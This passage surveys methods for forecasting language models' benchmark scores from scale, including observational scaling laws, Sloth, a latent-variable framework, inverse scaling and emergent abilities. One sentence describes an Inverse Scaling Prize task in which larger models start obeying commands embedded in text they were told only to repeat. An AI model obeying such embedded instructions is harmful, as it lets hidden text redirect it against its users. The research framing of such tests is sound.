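Each family has its own slopes $\theta_f$ and starting points $\nu_f$, while the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ depend on the task and are the same for every family. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a straight line for each family, with slope $w \cdot \theta_f$ and intercept $w \cdot \nu_f + c$. Families may therefore differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but two models with the same capabilities should get the same score on a new task, even if they come from different families.

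In each family that Ruan and colleagues examined, a straight line relates the first component to log compute with an R² above 0.9. The lines for the other components fit less closely. Since most families have only a few sizes, a high R² is weak evidence that the trend is straight, as the Llama forecast shows.

In a more severe test of the common S-curve, they fitted it to 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then used it to predict the scores of 30 larger ones. The tasks included four from BIG-bench, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers, which earlier work had described as abilities that appear abruptly with scale. For arithmetic, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level because too many of the smaller models were already close to perfect, and they removed GSM8K from the benchmarks used to calculate the components. Forecasts from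 the components had a much lower squared error than forecasts from training compute. For these tasks, they varied the split between fitted and predicted models in eight ways, and three components gave much lower overall error than compute or model size in seven of them.

The two methods do different jobs. To predict how well Llama 2 70B will unscramble words, the observational method needs that model's scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and the other standard tests, so the model must already be trained, whereas a forecast from compute is possible before training begins. Ruan and colleagues later revised the paper to stress that their predictions rest on benchmark scores rather than compute. Their held-out tests are good evidence that families share a relation between one set of scores and another, but they do not test whether a family's compute predicts either set.

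The method is useful when a new test is expensive to run or when a model's training compute is undisclosed, as with GPT-4. It also needs few models. Twelve models chosen from the 47 gave about the same curves as the full set for predicting grade-school mathematics scores with different prompting methods.

### Curves registered for later models

Ruan and colleagues used three components partly because that number gave the best predictions in most of their experiments, so their held-out results may overstate the method's accuracy. To guard against this, they published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on models released later. By September they had 20 new models to check, from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B.

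Ruan and colleagues report that the registered curves accurately predicted the new models' scores on the four BIG-bench tasks. On GSM8K the forecasts were reasonable, although the one for plain prompting, without worked reasoning, was somewhat off. The components still predicted scores better than training compute did there. They also tried three harder tests from a newer version of the leaderboard, with similar success. That result is a back-test because they fitted those curves afterwards, and they raised the compute limit so that the fit included more models with scores above chance.

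The rule they registered in May converts scores into other scores and gave no number for any particular model, so nobody could have used it then to predict how Llama 3.1 405B would do. This makes it a fair test of the common S-curve on new families. It is also stronger evidence than the original split, in which the fit included smaller models from the same families as many of the larger ones.

### Sloth: one slope for everyone, one offset per family

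Forecasting the performance of a model that does not yet exist requires a formula linking scale to capability. In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) compare two earlier approaches. They describe the best models in David Owen's 2024 study as giving every family the same slope and intercept, which allows forecasts for a new family from compute alone but ignores differences between families. The formula of Ruan and colleagues gives each family its own slope and intercept, which cannot be estimated when only one member of the family is known.

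Sloth takes a middle course. It assumes a few hidden skills, and for family $f$ with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, skill $k$ is

$$\text{skill}_{k} = \alpha_{f,k} + \beta_{k1}\log N + \beta_{k2}\log D + \beta_{k3}\log N \,\log D.$$

Only the offset $\alpha_{f,k}$ is specific to the family. Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of the skills, passed through an S-curve with its floor at chance. If $\beta_{k1} = \beta_{k2}$ and $\beta_{k3} = 0$, the skill depends only on $N$ times $D$, and so on compute. The last term lets the benefit of a larger network depend on how much text it is trained on. Maia Polo and colleagues added it after finding that scores on two difficult benchmarks hardly rose with size in Pythia, which was trained on little text, but rose steeply in Qwen2, which was trained on much more. Some of the apparent difference in slope between families may therefore come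 from training length.

Sharing skills across benchmarks also leaves fewer parameters to estimate. With three skills, 12 benchmarks and 30 families, Sloth has 159, while fitting a separate compute line to each benchmark, with one offset per family, requires 396.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on the leaderboard's 12 benchmarks. For each family, they hid every model except the smallest and predicted the hidden models' scores. They treated base and instruction-tuned versions as separate families but kept both out of the fit when testing either. Sloth's average error, in percentage points, was often lower than that of simpler methods, including Owen's shared curve, a compute line with family offsets, and an adaptation of the observational method that predicts the components from compute. Its errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that used size and tokens but modelled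 each benchmark separately. Treating size and tokens separately therefore seems to matter more for accuracy than the hidden skills do.

When the two smallest models in a family were available for fitting, a method could estimate a slope for that family alone. The methods still ranked much the same, so Sloth, which shares slopes across families, remained competitive even with a method that could fit the family's own slope.

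These tests are easier than a real forecast in one respect, because the fit used to predict an old family such as OPT or Pythia could include families released years later.

The data also make it hard to separate the effect of the amount of training text from the family offset. Every Llama 2 model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, every Pythia model on 0.3 trillion and every OPT model on 0.18 trillion. Because the token count is constant within each of these families, comparing models in the same family can't show the effect of more text. That effect has to be estimated from the few families that vary the token count, or from comparisons between families, where an offset can explain the same difference in scores.

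A formula can forecast ordinary models well and still misjudge the effect of an unusual change in one input, and Sloth's recommendations for dividing compute are a reason for caution. With about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, the recommendation for the skill labelled "reasoning" is 31 billion parameters and 0.18 trillion tokens, about 6 tokens per parameter. For "knowledge" it is 0.37 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about 40,000 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. Sloth's two token counts appear to be the lowest and highest that the calculation allowed, so the fitted formula may have no sensible optimum between them.

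### Treating the offset as uncertain

When only one model in a family has known scores, Sloth estimates the family's offsets from that model alone, so anything unusual about the model is attributed to the whole family. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, which has several researchers in common with Sloth, keeps the shared slopes but treats each family's offsets as random draws from a bell curve. It uses data from all the families to estimate how much the offsets vary together, then uses a new family's scores to update the offsets expected for that family.

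A simplified example with one skill shows the difference. Suppose family offsets vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 log-odds, and a single model's score deviates from its family's line by 0.25. The first model of a new family comes in 0.4 above the trend. A fixed offset takes the whole 0.4 as the family's lead. The random-offset estimate is

$$0.4 \times \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 0.25^2} = 0.32,$$

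because part of the lead is probably luck. With the earlier slope of 0.8, the compute multiple falls from 3.2 to 2.5.

The same calculation shows how much scoring one model narrows the prediction for the rest of its family. Where the trend predicts 50%, the 95% range for a family's expected score is about 27% to 73% if none of its models has been scored, and 47% to 68% if one has. A new model's actual score will vary more widely than this, because it also scatters around the expected score.

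The framework represents that scatter with a beta distribution, which keeps scores between 0 and 100%. For an expected score $\mu$ on benchmark $j$, the variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/(1+\phi_j)$, so a larger $\phi_j$ means scores cluster more tightly. If $\phi_j$ is 99, the standard deviation is 5 points at an expected score of 50% and 3 points at 90%. Sloth instead gives a single number, an estimate of the median score.

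*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* also proves that, if its model is correct, its estimates of the shared slopes and skill weights approach the true values as the number of families grows, even if each family stays small. This result suggests that a forecaster learns more about the shared trend from scoring a few models in many new families than from studying one family closely. The paper criticises Sloth for lacking such a guarantee, and the approach of Ruan and colleagues for needing too many coefficients and predicting poorly. The criticism about poor predictions concerns forecasts that start from scale, which Ruan and colleagues did not attempt in their main tests.

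| | Observational scaling laws | Sloth | Latent variable framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies by family | Slope and intercept for each component | Intercept for each skill | Intercept for each skill, drawn from a common distribution |
| What families share | Curve from components to scores | Slopes and curves from skills to scores | Slopes, curves and the spread of intercepts |
| Needed from a new family | The target's own benchmark scores | Usually one scored model | None in principle, though one narrows the range |
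| Reported accuracy | Much lower squared error than compute on BIG-bench tasks | Often lower average error than simpler methods | 95% intervals contain nearly all scores |

The three accuracy results are not comparable. Observational scaling laws predict from the target's own scores, Sloth's result is an average error for unseen models in the same family as an observed one, and the last column measures coverage rather than error. None of them establishes the typical error, in points, of a forecast for an entirely new family.

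Forecasting a family with no known member also assumes that the new family resembles past ones. The families in the framework are a working grouping and may not be a random sample of all possible families. A family trained on a new kind of data may have an offset to which the bell curve assigns almost no probability.

### Do the components measure capabilities?

In all three methods, the hidden quantities are called capabilities or skills. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, Kearns (2025) asks whether that description is justified. Construct validity is a psychology term for whether a test measures the trait it is supposed to measure.

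The thesis makes two objections to observational scaling laws. First, scale dominates benchmark performance, so the main principal component may reflect little more than the number of parameters. Second, principal component analysis assigns as much variation as it can to each component in turn and does not account for measurement error. As a result, it treats the effects of contaminated or mislabelled questions as capability, and its components fit the chosen benchmarks too closely to generalize to new ones.

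On the first point, parameter count cannot be the whole explanation, at least in Ruan and colleagues' data. Phi-1.5 has 1.3 billion parameters and OPT 66B has 66 billion, but Phi-1.5 scores higher on MMLU, ARC-Challenge, Winogrande, TruthfulQA and HumanEval. A component that averages these scores must also reflect how well the developer trained the model. But the objection is still a good reason not to read "general capability" as a mental faculty like those psychologists infer in people. A good summary of effective scale may be enough for forecasting.

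The second objection directly concerns forecasts. Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which model size influences capabilities, capabilities influence scores, and a separate term accounts for measurement error. On leaderboard data, it predicted scores on benchmarks not used in the fit more accurately than observational scaling laws did. This tested generalisation to new benchmarks, so it does not show whether the model would better predict a new family's scores. Sloth and the latent variable framework already have part of this structure, since both make skills depend on scale.

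Sloth's skill names have a similar weakness. Maia Polo and colleagues named the skills by looking at which benchmarks carried the most weight, and they say the interpretation was subjective. The "instruction following" skill appears clearly when the model has three hidden skills, but not when it has two or four. A claim that a family is strong in "instruction following" therefore depends on using three skills, although forecasts of benchmark scores can still hold when the number changes.

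### What a family offset can hide

The main weakness of these methods is that a family term can absorb any departure from the trend. Suppose the trend predicts 50% for the only known model of a new family and the model scores 30%. An offset of −0.85 log-odds makes the fit perfect, as an offset of +0.85 would if the model had scored 70%. If the family also has its own slope, two models can always be fitted exactly. A small residual in such a fit therefore doesn't show whether the family follows the trend. Maia Polo and colleagues say that in practice the offset absorbs all the hidden features of a family, including its data quality and post-training. When they predicted scores on AgentBench, a set of tasks for models acting as agents, they dropped the family offsets to avoid overfitting.

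Fitting Sloth with one offset common to all families more directly tests whether scale alone predicts a new family's scores. On some benchmarks, the errors were close to those of the full version, but the researchers chose the number of skills that worked best for each version, which makes both look more accurate than they should. This version also still uses parameters and tokens separately, so its success would not show that compute alone is enough. MMLU scores varied by 37 points among models trained with about 10²³ FLOP, which suggests that compute alone is not enough on that benchmark.

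Using an offset also assumes that the family is uniform. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that members of one family may differ in efficiency, and Falcon is an example in their data. Its smallest model was trained on 350 tokens per parameter, the next on 214, and the two largest on 25 and 19. An offset estimated from the smallest model would partly reflect its long training, so a forecaster who applied it to the largest would wrongly include that effect.

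A forecaster can limit the problem by fixing a family's offset from its known members and then testing the prediction on a larger one. An accurate prediction supports the shared slope, while the size of the offset shows how far off the shared trend would have been without data from that family. Reports that give only the error after correcting for the offset omit the offset's size, which matters most to someone forecasting a new developer's first model.

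## Tasks on which scores do not rise smoothly

The forecasts described so far assume that a task's scores rise with scale along a curve of known shape. But on some tasks, scores scatter widely, stay flat or fall as models get larger. The usual formulas can then fail, whether the forecaster fits them to a family's own small models or to models from other families.

### Six patterns in 46 tasks

In July 2025, Lourie and colleagues sorted the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' results by how scores change as loss improves. For each task, they compared the score $y$ with the loss $x$ on held-out text and looked for a close fit to a formula such as

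$$y = a e^{cx} + b.$$

An exponential curve in $x$ becomes a straight line when the horizontal axis shows $e^{cx}$ instead of $x$. Eighteen tasks (39%) improved along such a line, and the other 28 fell into five groups. On inverse tasks, scores fall as loss improves. On nonmonotonic tasks, they change direction. On noisy tasks, scores follow a trend but scatter widely around it, and on trendless tasks they show no visible trend. On breakthrough tasks, scores stay low and then climb along an S-curve.

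The next table gives an invented example of each pattern. Five models are equally spaced along the transformed loss axis, and the forecast for the fifth extends a straight line through the first three.

| Pattern | Scores, from highest loss to lowest | Forecast for fifth model | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Inverse | 50, 46, 42, 38, 34% | 34% | 0 |
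| Nonmonotonic | 30, 37, 44, 41, 36% | 58% | 22 too high |
| Noisy | 30, 42, 36, 40, 54% | 45% | 9 too low |
| Trendless | 25, 24, 26, 24, 25% | 26.5% | 1.5 too high |
| Breakthrough | 25, 26, 27, 45, 75% | 29% | 46 too low |

The 39% figure therefore does not measure how many tasks a forecaster can predict. A steady fall is as easy to extend as a steady rise, almost any sensible forecast will be close on a trendless task, and an S-curve might predict some of the breakthrough tasks. A task can also count as predictable without passing a forecasting test, because Lourie and colleagues judged the fit over all the models at once instead of holding out the larger ones.

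The result also depends on the models tested. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters and most were far smaller, so scores on some of the flat tasks may start to rise at sizes the study did not cover. The paper gives no numerical threshold for a close fit, so another researcher might classify borderline tasks differently. Even if the 46 tasks were a random sample of all tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the share of predictable ones would be about 25% to 53%. The study is good evidence that irregular tasks are common in ordinary benchmark collections, but weaker evidence that they are the majority.

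### The text used to measure loss

Researchers who compare models trained on different text have to measure every model's loss on the same held-out text. Lourie and colleagues show that which text they choose can change which training data looks better. They compared models trained on C4's web pages with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture, and measured loss both on C4 and on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

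On HellaSwag, the C4 and RedPajama models followed the same curve when their scores were plotted against loss on C4. When the scores were plotted against loss on code, the C4 models appeared much better, even where their loss was higher. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models scored higher than the C4 models at a given loss on C4 but lower at a given loss on code.

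The models and their scores were the same in both plots. A likely explanation, which Lourie and colleagues do not test, is that RedPajama contains source code and C4 has very little. A small RedPajama model can predict code fairly well. A C4 model must be larger or train longer to reach the same loss on code, and by then it is also better at ordinary prose.

A forecaster working with one family trained on one mixture of text can avoid this problem by measuring loss on the same held-out text throughout. The risk is greater when the curve relating loss to accuracy includes models trained on other text, as in Meta's forecast for Llama 3 and Marin's for Delphi. Both used the loss on benchmark answers, which is closer to the task than the loss on general text but can still favour one training mixture over another.

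Models with the same loss can also differ in accuracy for other reasons. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained at ByteDance and found that smaller ones could beat larger ones on the CEval benchmark at the same training loss. They attribute this to the extra training steps small models need to reach that loss. On GSM8K, models whose learning rate had fallen during training scored worse than models with a constant rate at the same loss. A curve fitted to checkpoints with a high learning rate could therefore overestimate the finished model's score.

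### The same task in two studies

Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre and colleagues' results with DataDecide, a 2025 collection of small models trained on many mixtures of text. The two studies shared ten tasks. To put both on the same axis, Lourie and colleagues measured the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints, from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters.

MMLU and CommonsenseQA, two of the ten tasks, show how much results can differ between Gadre and colleagues' study and DataDecide. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but with very different amounts of scatter and along different curves. CommonsenseQA scores were nonmonotonic in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean scaling law in DataDecide.

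Some of these differences probably come from how the models were tested. The two studies used evaluation software with different prompts and numbers of worked examples, and Gadre and colleagues' version of CommonsenseQA had fewer answer choices. A scaling law fitted to CommonsenseQA scores therefore applies only to the test setup that produced them.

Lourie and colleagues attribute the lack of a trend on BoolQ in DataDecide to the models' narrow range of losses. A narrow range can hide a real trend. Suppose a score rises by 10 points over a wide range of losses, and individual models vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the models are spread evenly over the whole range, the trend explains about 48% of the variance in scores. If they cover only a fifth of it, the trend explains about 4%, and a plot would look like random scatter. Many public families, such as Gemma,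 cover a narrow range, so a flat line through one family is weak evidence that scores on a task do not improve with scale.

### Inverse scaling

A fall in scores as models grow can also be real. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. It received 99 submissions over two rounds. The organisers tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, including private models that the contestants could not have tuned their tasks to. Eleven tasks won third prizes, but none met the criteria for a second prize or the grand prize.

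McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

- **Strong priors.** A model repeats something it memorised instead of following the prompt. Asked to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quote ends in "heavy", larger models more often prefer "fonder".
- **Unwanted imitation.** A model copies mistakes that are common in human writing, such as rejecting a valid logical argument.
- **Distractor tasks.** A model solves an easier problem that resembles the real one. When a question asks what a beagle is *not*, larger models tend to ignore the "not" and answer "dog".
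- **Misleading examples.** The worked examples in the prompt are correct but also fit a wrong rule.

The last cause applies to hindsight neglect, the task OpenAI used to illustrate the limits of its forecasts for GPT-4. The model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a man takes a bet with a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 90% chance of losing $50, and he wins. The right answer is that he should not have taken it, because on average he would lose $35. In the worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so judging by the outcome alone always gives the right answer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models generally start near chance on this task and fall below it at around 10²² FLOP.

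On most of the winning tasks, the decline appeared in most of the model families, so it was not specific to one developer's training method. The contest doesn't show how common such tasks are, because the contestants were looking for them.

### Declines that turn upward

The distractor explanation implies that scores may stop falling as models get larger. McKenzie and colleagues describe three stages. Small models can do neither the easier task nor the real one, so their answers are close to random. Larger models can do only the easier task, so they confidently give the wrong answer. Still larger models may learn to do the real task.

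This can be written as a simple formula for two-choice questions on which the two tasks have different answers. Let $d$ be the share of questions on which a model can do at least the easier task, and $t$ the share on which it can also do the real one. The model is right on the share $t$, wrong on the share $d - t$, and guesses on the rest:

$$\text{accuracy} = t + \frac{1-d}{2}.$$

In the following hypothetical example, both abilities only ever improve, and a forecaster fits a straight line to the first four models.

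| Training compute (FLOP) | $d$ | $t$ | Accuracy | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10²¹ | 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 10²² | 50% | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| 10²³ | 80% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 10²⁴ | 96% | 50% | 52% | 10% |
| 10²⁵ | 100% | 90% | 90% | 0% |

The line fits the first four scores exactly, but its forecasts are 42 points too low for the fifth model and 90 points too low for the sixth. A back-test on the first four models would not have revealed the problem, because a line through the first three predicts the fourth exactly.

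Scores that fall as models grow can rise again at larger scale. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. The largest PaLM model has 540 billion parameters and used five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Only four of the tasks still showed inverse scaling. Wei and colleagues attribute the upturns to distractor tasks that only sufficiently large models can avoid.

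Some of these recoveries were small. On the questions with an added "not" and on the logical arguments, the largest PaLM model did better than the next largest but still worse than the smallest. An upturn of a few points doesn't mean that scores will keep rising.

GPT-4 reversed the decline on hindsight neglect, according to OpenAI's technical report. McKenzie and colleagues obtained mixed results for GPT-4 on five of the prize tasks. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the logical arguments but scored below chance, and below every GPT-3 model, on the altered quotes. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's training method secret, so scale may not be the only reason for the improvements. A forecaster who had extended the GPT-3 trends to GPT-4 would have been roughly right about the quotes and badly wrong about hindsight neglect, and could not have told from the scores alone which forecast would fail.

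Scores can also rise with scale and then fall. In one prize task, the model has to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Scores rose up to about 10²¹ FLOP, as models learned to copy the pattern, and then fell as they began to follow the commands. A forecast from the smallest models would have underestimated this security problem.

More recent work suggests that reversals of this kind usually affect a small part of a benchmark. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 questions (7.7%). The share ranges from 3.9% on the science and mathematics part of MMLU to 11.3% on BoolQ. On the 115 questions, the small models averaged 66.1% and the large ones 41.5%. If the large models had matched the small ones on these questions,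 their overall score would have been only about 1.9 points higher. Even this may be an overestimate, because selecting questions on which small models did better favors those on which they were lucky.

Models that process images as well as text show the same problem on a minority of tasks. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) re-tested 375 cases of inverse scaling with prompts that asked the models to reason step by step. The typical gap between the smaller and the larger model disappeared, but in about a quarter of cases the smaller model kept a clear lead. Whether a task shows inverse scaling can therefore depend on the prompt.

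### Grouping questions by difficulty

Xu and colleagues try to make irregular benchmarks easier to forecast by splitting them up. A single curve fits a benchmark badly if some questions start to improve at low compute, others only at high compute, and a few not at all. Their method has four steps:

1. Run each small model 100 times on every question and record the share of correct answers.
2. Group questions whose success rates change with model size in a similar way.
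3. Fit a separate curve to each group, drop the groups that show no usable trend, and extrapolate the rest.
4. Convert the predicted score on the remaining questions into a score on the whole benchmark.

The curve for each group is

$$y(C) = g + (1-g)\,e^{-aC^{-b}-c}.$$

The formula resembles Krajewski and colleagues' direct law, with a floor $g$ for guessing and a constant $c$ that allows a ceiling below 100%. The derivation assumes that the questions in a group have similar losses, which is why they are grouped.

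Xu and colleagues tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter model, using eight smaller models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters. The extrapolation ratio is about 27, based on their published figures. The average error was 1.55 points (1.36 in the first version of the paper). The table compares the method's errors, in points, with those of two simpler methods.

| Benchmark | Grouped questions | One direct curve | Loss first, then score |
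|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.68 | 4.00 | 9.39 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.79 | 3.86 | 6.95 |
| BBH (hard BIG-bench tasks) | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.33 |
| TriviaQA | 1.97 | 0.68 | 5.81 |
| MBPP | 2.42 | 1.75 | 5.52 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 1.64 | 6.00 | 1.41 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 1.05 | 4.11 | 5.37 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 1.39 | 3.72 | 5.55 |
| Average | 1.55 | 3.10 | 5.29 |

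Grouping gave the smallest error on five of the eight benchmarks, and its main advantage was avoiding large misses. With three other ways of grouping the questions, the average error was between 2.5 and 3.1 points, so the choice of procedure accounts for more than half of the improvement over a single curve. This was also a back-test, so it doesn't show how well the procedure would have done if the researchers had fixed it in advance.

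The last step, estimating the full score from the questions that were kept, matters most on the least regular benchmarks. Xu and colleagues' method extrapolated only 53% of the questions on BBH, compared with 94% on MMLU-Pro. They assumed that the score on all of BBH has a stable relation to the score on the questions they kept, and they calibrated that relation with results from existing models such as Qwen2-72B. The forecast would miss a sudden improvement on the omitted questions if it occurred in a new family but not in the older models.

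Forecasts were also less accurate when the target model differed from the small models. Forecasts for a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters, made using groups derived from dense models, had an average error of 3.1 points and a maximum error of 8.1. A single direct curve had an average error of 4.0 points for the same model.

### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Two other proposals use early results from the target's own training run. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fitted curve with a small neural network trained on the histories of 144 DataDecide runs, each scored on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network takes the benchmark scores from the first 20% of training and the model's probabilities for individual tokens of held-out text, and predicts the scores for the rest of training.

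The network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert loss into accuracy, even though the curves were given the true future loss. The network's error was also lower on 13 tasks that the researchers had left out of its training. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the actual scores, close to the intended 80%.

About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the logistic curves with a network that uses the run's earlier scores, and only about 10% came from the individual token probabilities. The curves do not use those earlier scores, so the comparison partly measures the value of knowing how this particular model has done so far. BoolQ remained hard to predict, with an error of 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for a baseline that always predicts the average score from the training data.

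In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for a better predictor of accuracy than loss. They give the model an expert-written solution and measure how well it predicts each token, for example by how often the expert's token is among the model's five most probable choices. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give the right next step a high probability, so these measures can improve while the benchmark score is flat. Combining ten measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 candidate metrics. To choose one, they fit the candidates to the first half of the early checkpoints and check which extrapolates best to the second half.

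They tested the metrics on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps and applied them to the final checkpoint, at 1.4 million steps. On HellaSwag, the error was 0.3 points with the proxy metric and 9.4 points with loss. Across ten benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with the number of training steps.

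HellaSwag is a favourable example for the proxy metric, which had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, its error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the forecast from loss. On OpenBookQA, its error was 6.9 points, while the forecast from training steps was almost exactly right. All ten results come from one run of one model, so their errors are probably related.

Both methods extrapolate from the early part of a training run to later in the same run, rather than from small models to a large one. A developer must use 20% of the target model's training compute before applying the first method, and about 6% before applying the second. The methods can therefore help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start one. Patel and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their curves also hold across model sizes.

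### Checks before trusting a fit

Some irregular trends come from faults in the test, so a forecaster should first read a sample of the questions with their official answers. The evaluation software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments had wrong answers for Social IQa, and Lourie and colleagues therefore left that task out of their analysis. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize had contractors answer at least 50 questions from each winning task, and the contractors' answers matched the official ones at least 98% of the time. This check guarded against awarding a prize to a test with swapped true/false answers, on which more capable models would score lower.

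The next check is whether the small models could reveal a trend at all. If scores are expected to rise by 2 points over the range of the fit and the noise is 3 points, a flat line is little evidence against a trend, and the forecaster needs a wider range of models or more questions. Plotting the scores also helps, because a curve can explain most of the variance and still overestimate the scores of all the largest models.

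A forecaster can then repeat the fit without the largest of the small models, and again without the two largest. If the forecast for the target moves in the same direction each time, the curve probably has the wrong shape. The forecaster can also repeat the fit with loss measured on a different text and with a different prompt format. If these changes move the forecast by more than the acceptable error, the forecast is not ready to use.

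None of this would reveal the upturn in the distractor example, but a score clearly below chance is a warning sign. Hindsight neglect has 315 questions, so guessing is unlikely to produce a score below about 44%. Such a score suggests that the model is following a wrong rule, which a larger model may no longer follow.

The forecaster can look for this by adding questions on which the easier task and the real one have the same answer, such as good bets that win. Under the simple formula above, accuracy on the added questions is $(1+d)/2$, and $t$ is the sum of the accuracies on the original and added questions minus 100%. In the example, accuracies on the original and added questions are 40% and 60% at 10²¹ FLOP, 30% and 75% at 10²², and 20% and 90% at 10²³, so $t$ is 0%, 5% and 10%. The ability to do the real task is therefore growing while the benchmark score falls. With 315 questions of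 each kind, the standard error is about 3 to 4 points, so the forecaster could be fairly confident of this growth only at 10²³ FLOP, one step before the score turns upward.

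## Benchmarks on which the small models score near zero

On a hard benchmark, such as competition mathematics, every model in a ladder may get almost every problem wrong even though the target model will do well. This is the breakthrough pattern described in the previous section. The ladder's scores then give the forecaster very little information about where the curve will rise or how steeply.

### Why the curve is undetermined

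The table compares two invented S-curves on a test of 250 questions. The steep one reaches 50% at about 3 × 10²² FLOP and the gentle one at about 3 × 10²⁵.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Steep curve | Expected right answers | Gentle curve | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.003% | 0.0 | 0.15% | 0.4 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.06% | 0.1 | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.1% | 2.7 | 1.1% | 2.7 |
| 10²³ | 82% | 204 | 7.6% | 19 |

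Two curves could both fit the results of three small models that answer 0, 0 and 3 questions correctly, but the curves' forecasts for 10²³ FLOP differ by 74 points.

Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the AIME scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. The curve predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. In a larger sample of attempts, the two small models solved about 0.2% and 0.7% of problems. The fit used ten attempts at each of 60 problems, so they would be expected to get only about 1 and 4 answers right. The smallest model had roughly a one-in-three chance of getting nothing right, and a logistic curve fitted to a zero and a small positive score can be arbitrarily steep.

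### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of scales and then rose well above it. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concludes that one cannot predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. The table gives some of its examples, with the training compute of the first model to score clearly above chance.

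| Task | Family | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

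Flat scores across model sizes can be misleading, as they were on the Word in Context benchmark. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance without that change, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

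Some techniques also helped only above a certain scale. Asking LaMDA, a family of Google models, to write out its reasoning before answering improved its results on mathematical word problems only once training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP.

Wei and colleagues warned that these thresholds depend on the training recipe, and results from later models support this. The smallest Phi model, for example, scored well above chance on MMLU with less than a hundredth of the training compute in the table. A threshold observed in one family is therefore a poor predictor of the threshold in another.

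### The argument that the metric causes the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the models in these examples improve steadily and that the scoring rule makes the improvement look abrupt. An answer of ten tokens, each with the same independent chance of being right, again serves as an example.

| Chance that each token is right | Answers with all ten tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens |
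|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

Exact match gives no credit for an answer with one wrong token. Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% therefore barely changes the score, while raising it from 80% to 90% more than triples the score. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily across the whole range.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest model. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model solved some. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each additional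 token in the answer, as the formula predicts.

Part of the original jump came from the choice of models. The largest had 175 billion parameters and the next largest 6.7 billion, so the graph had no points in between, and even a gradual rise over that 26-fold range would look sudden.

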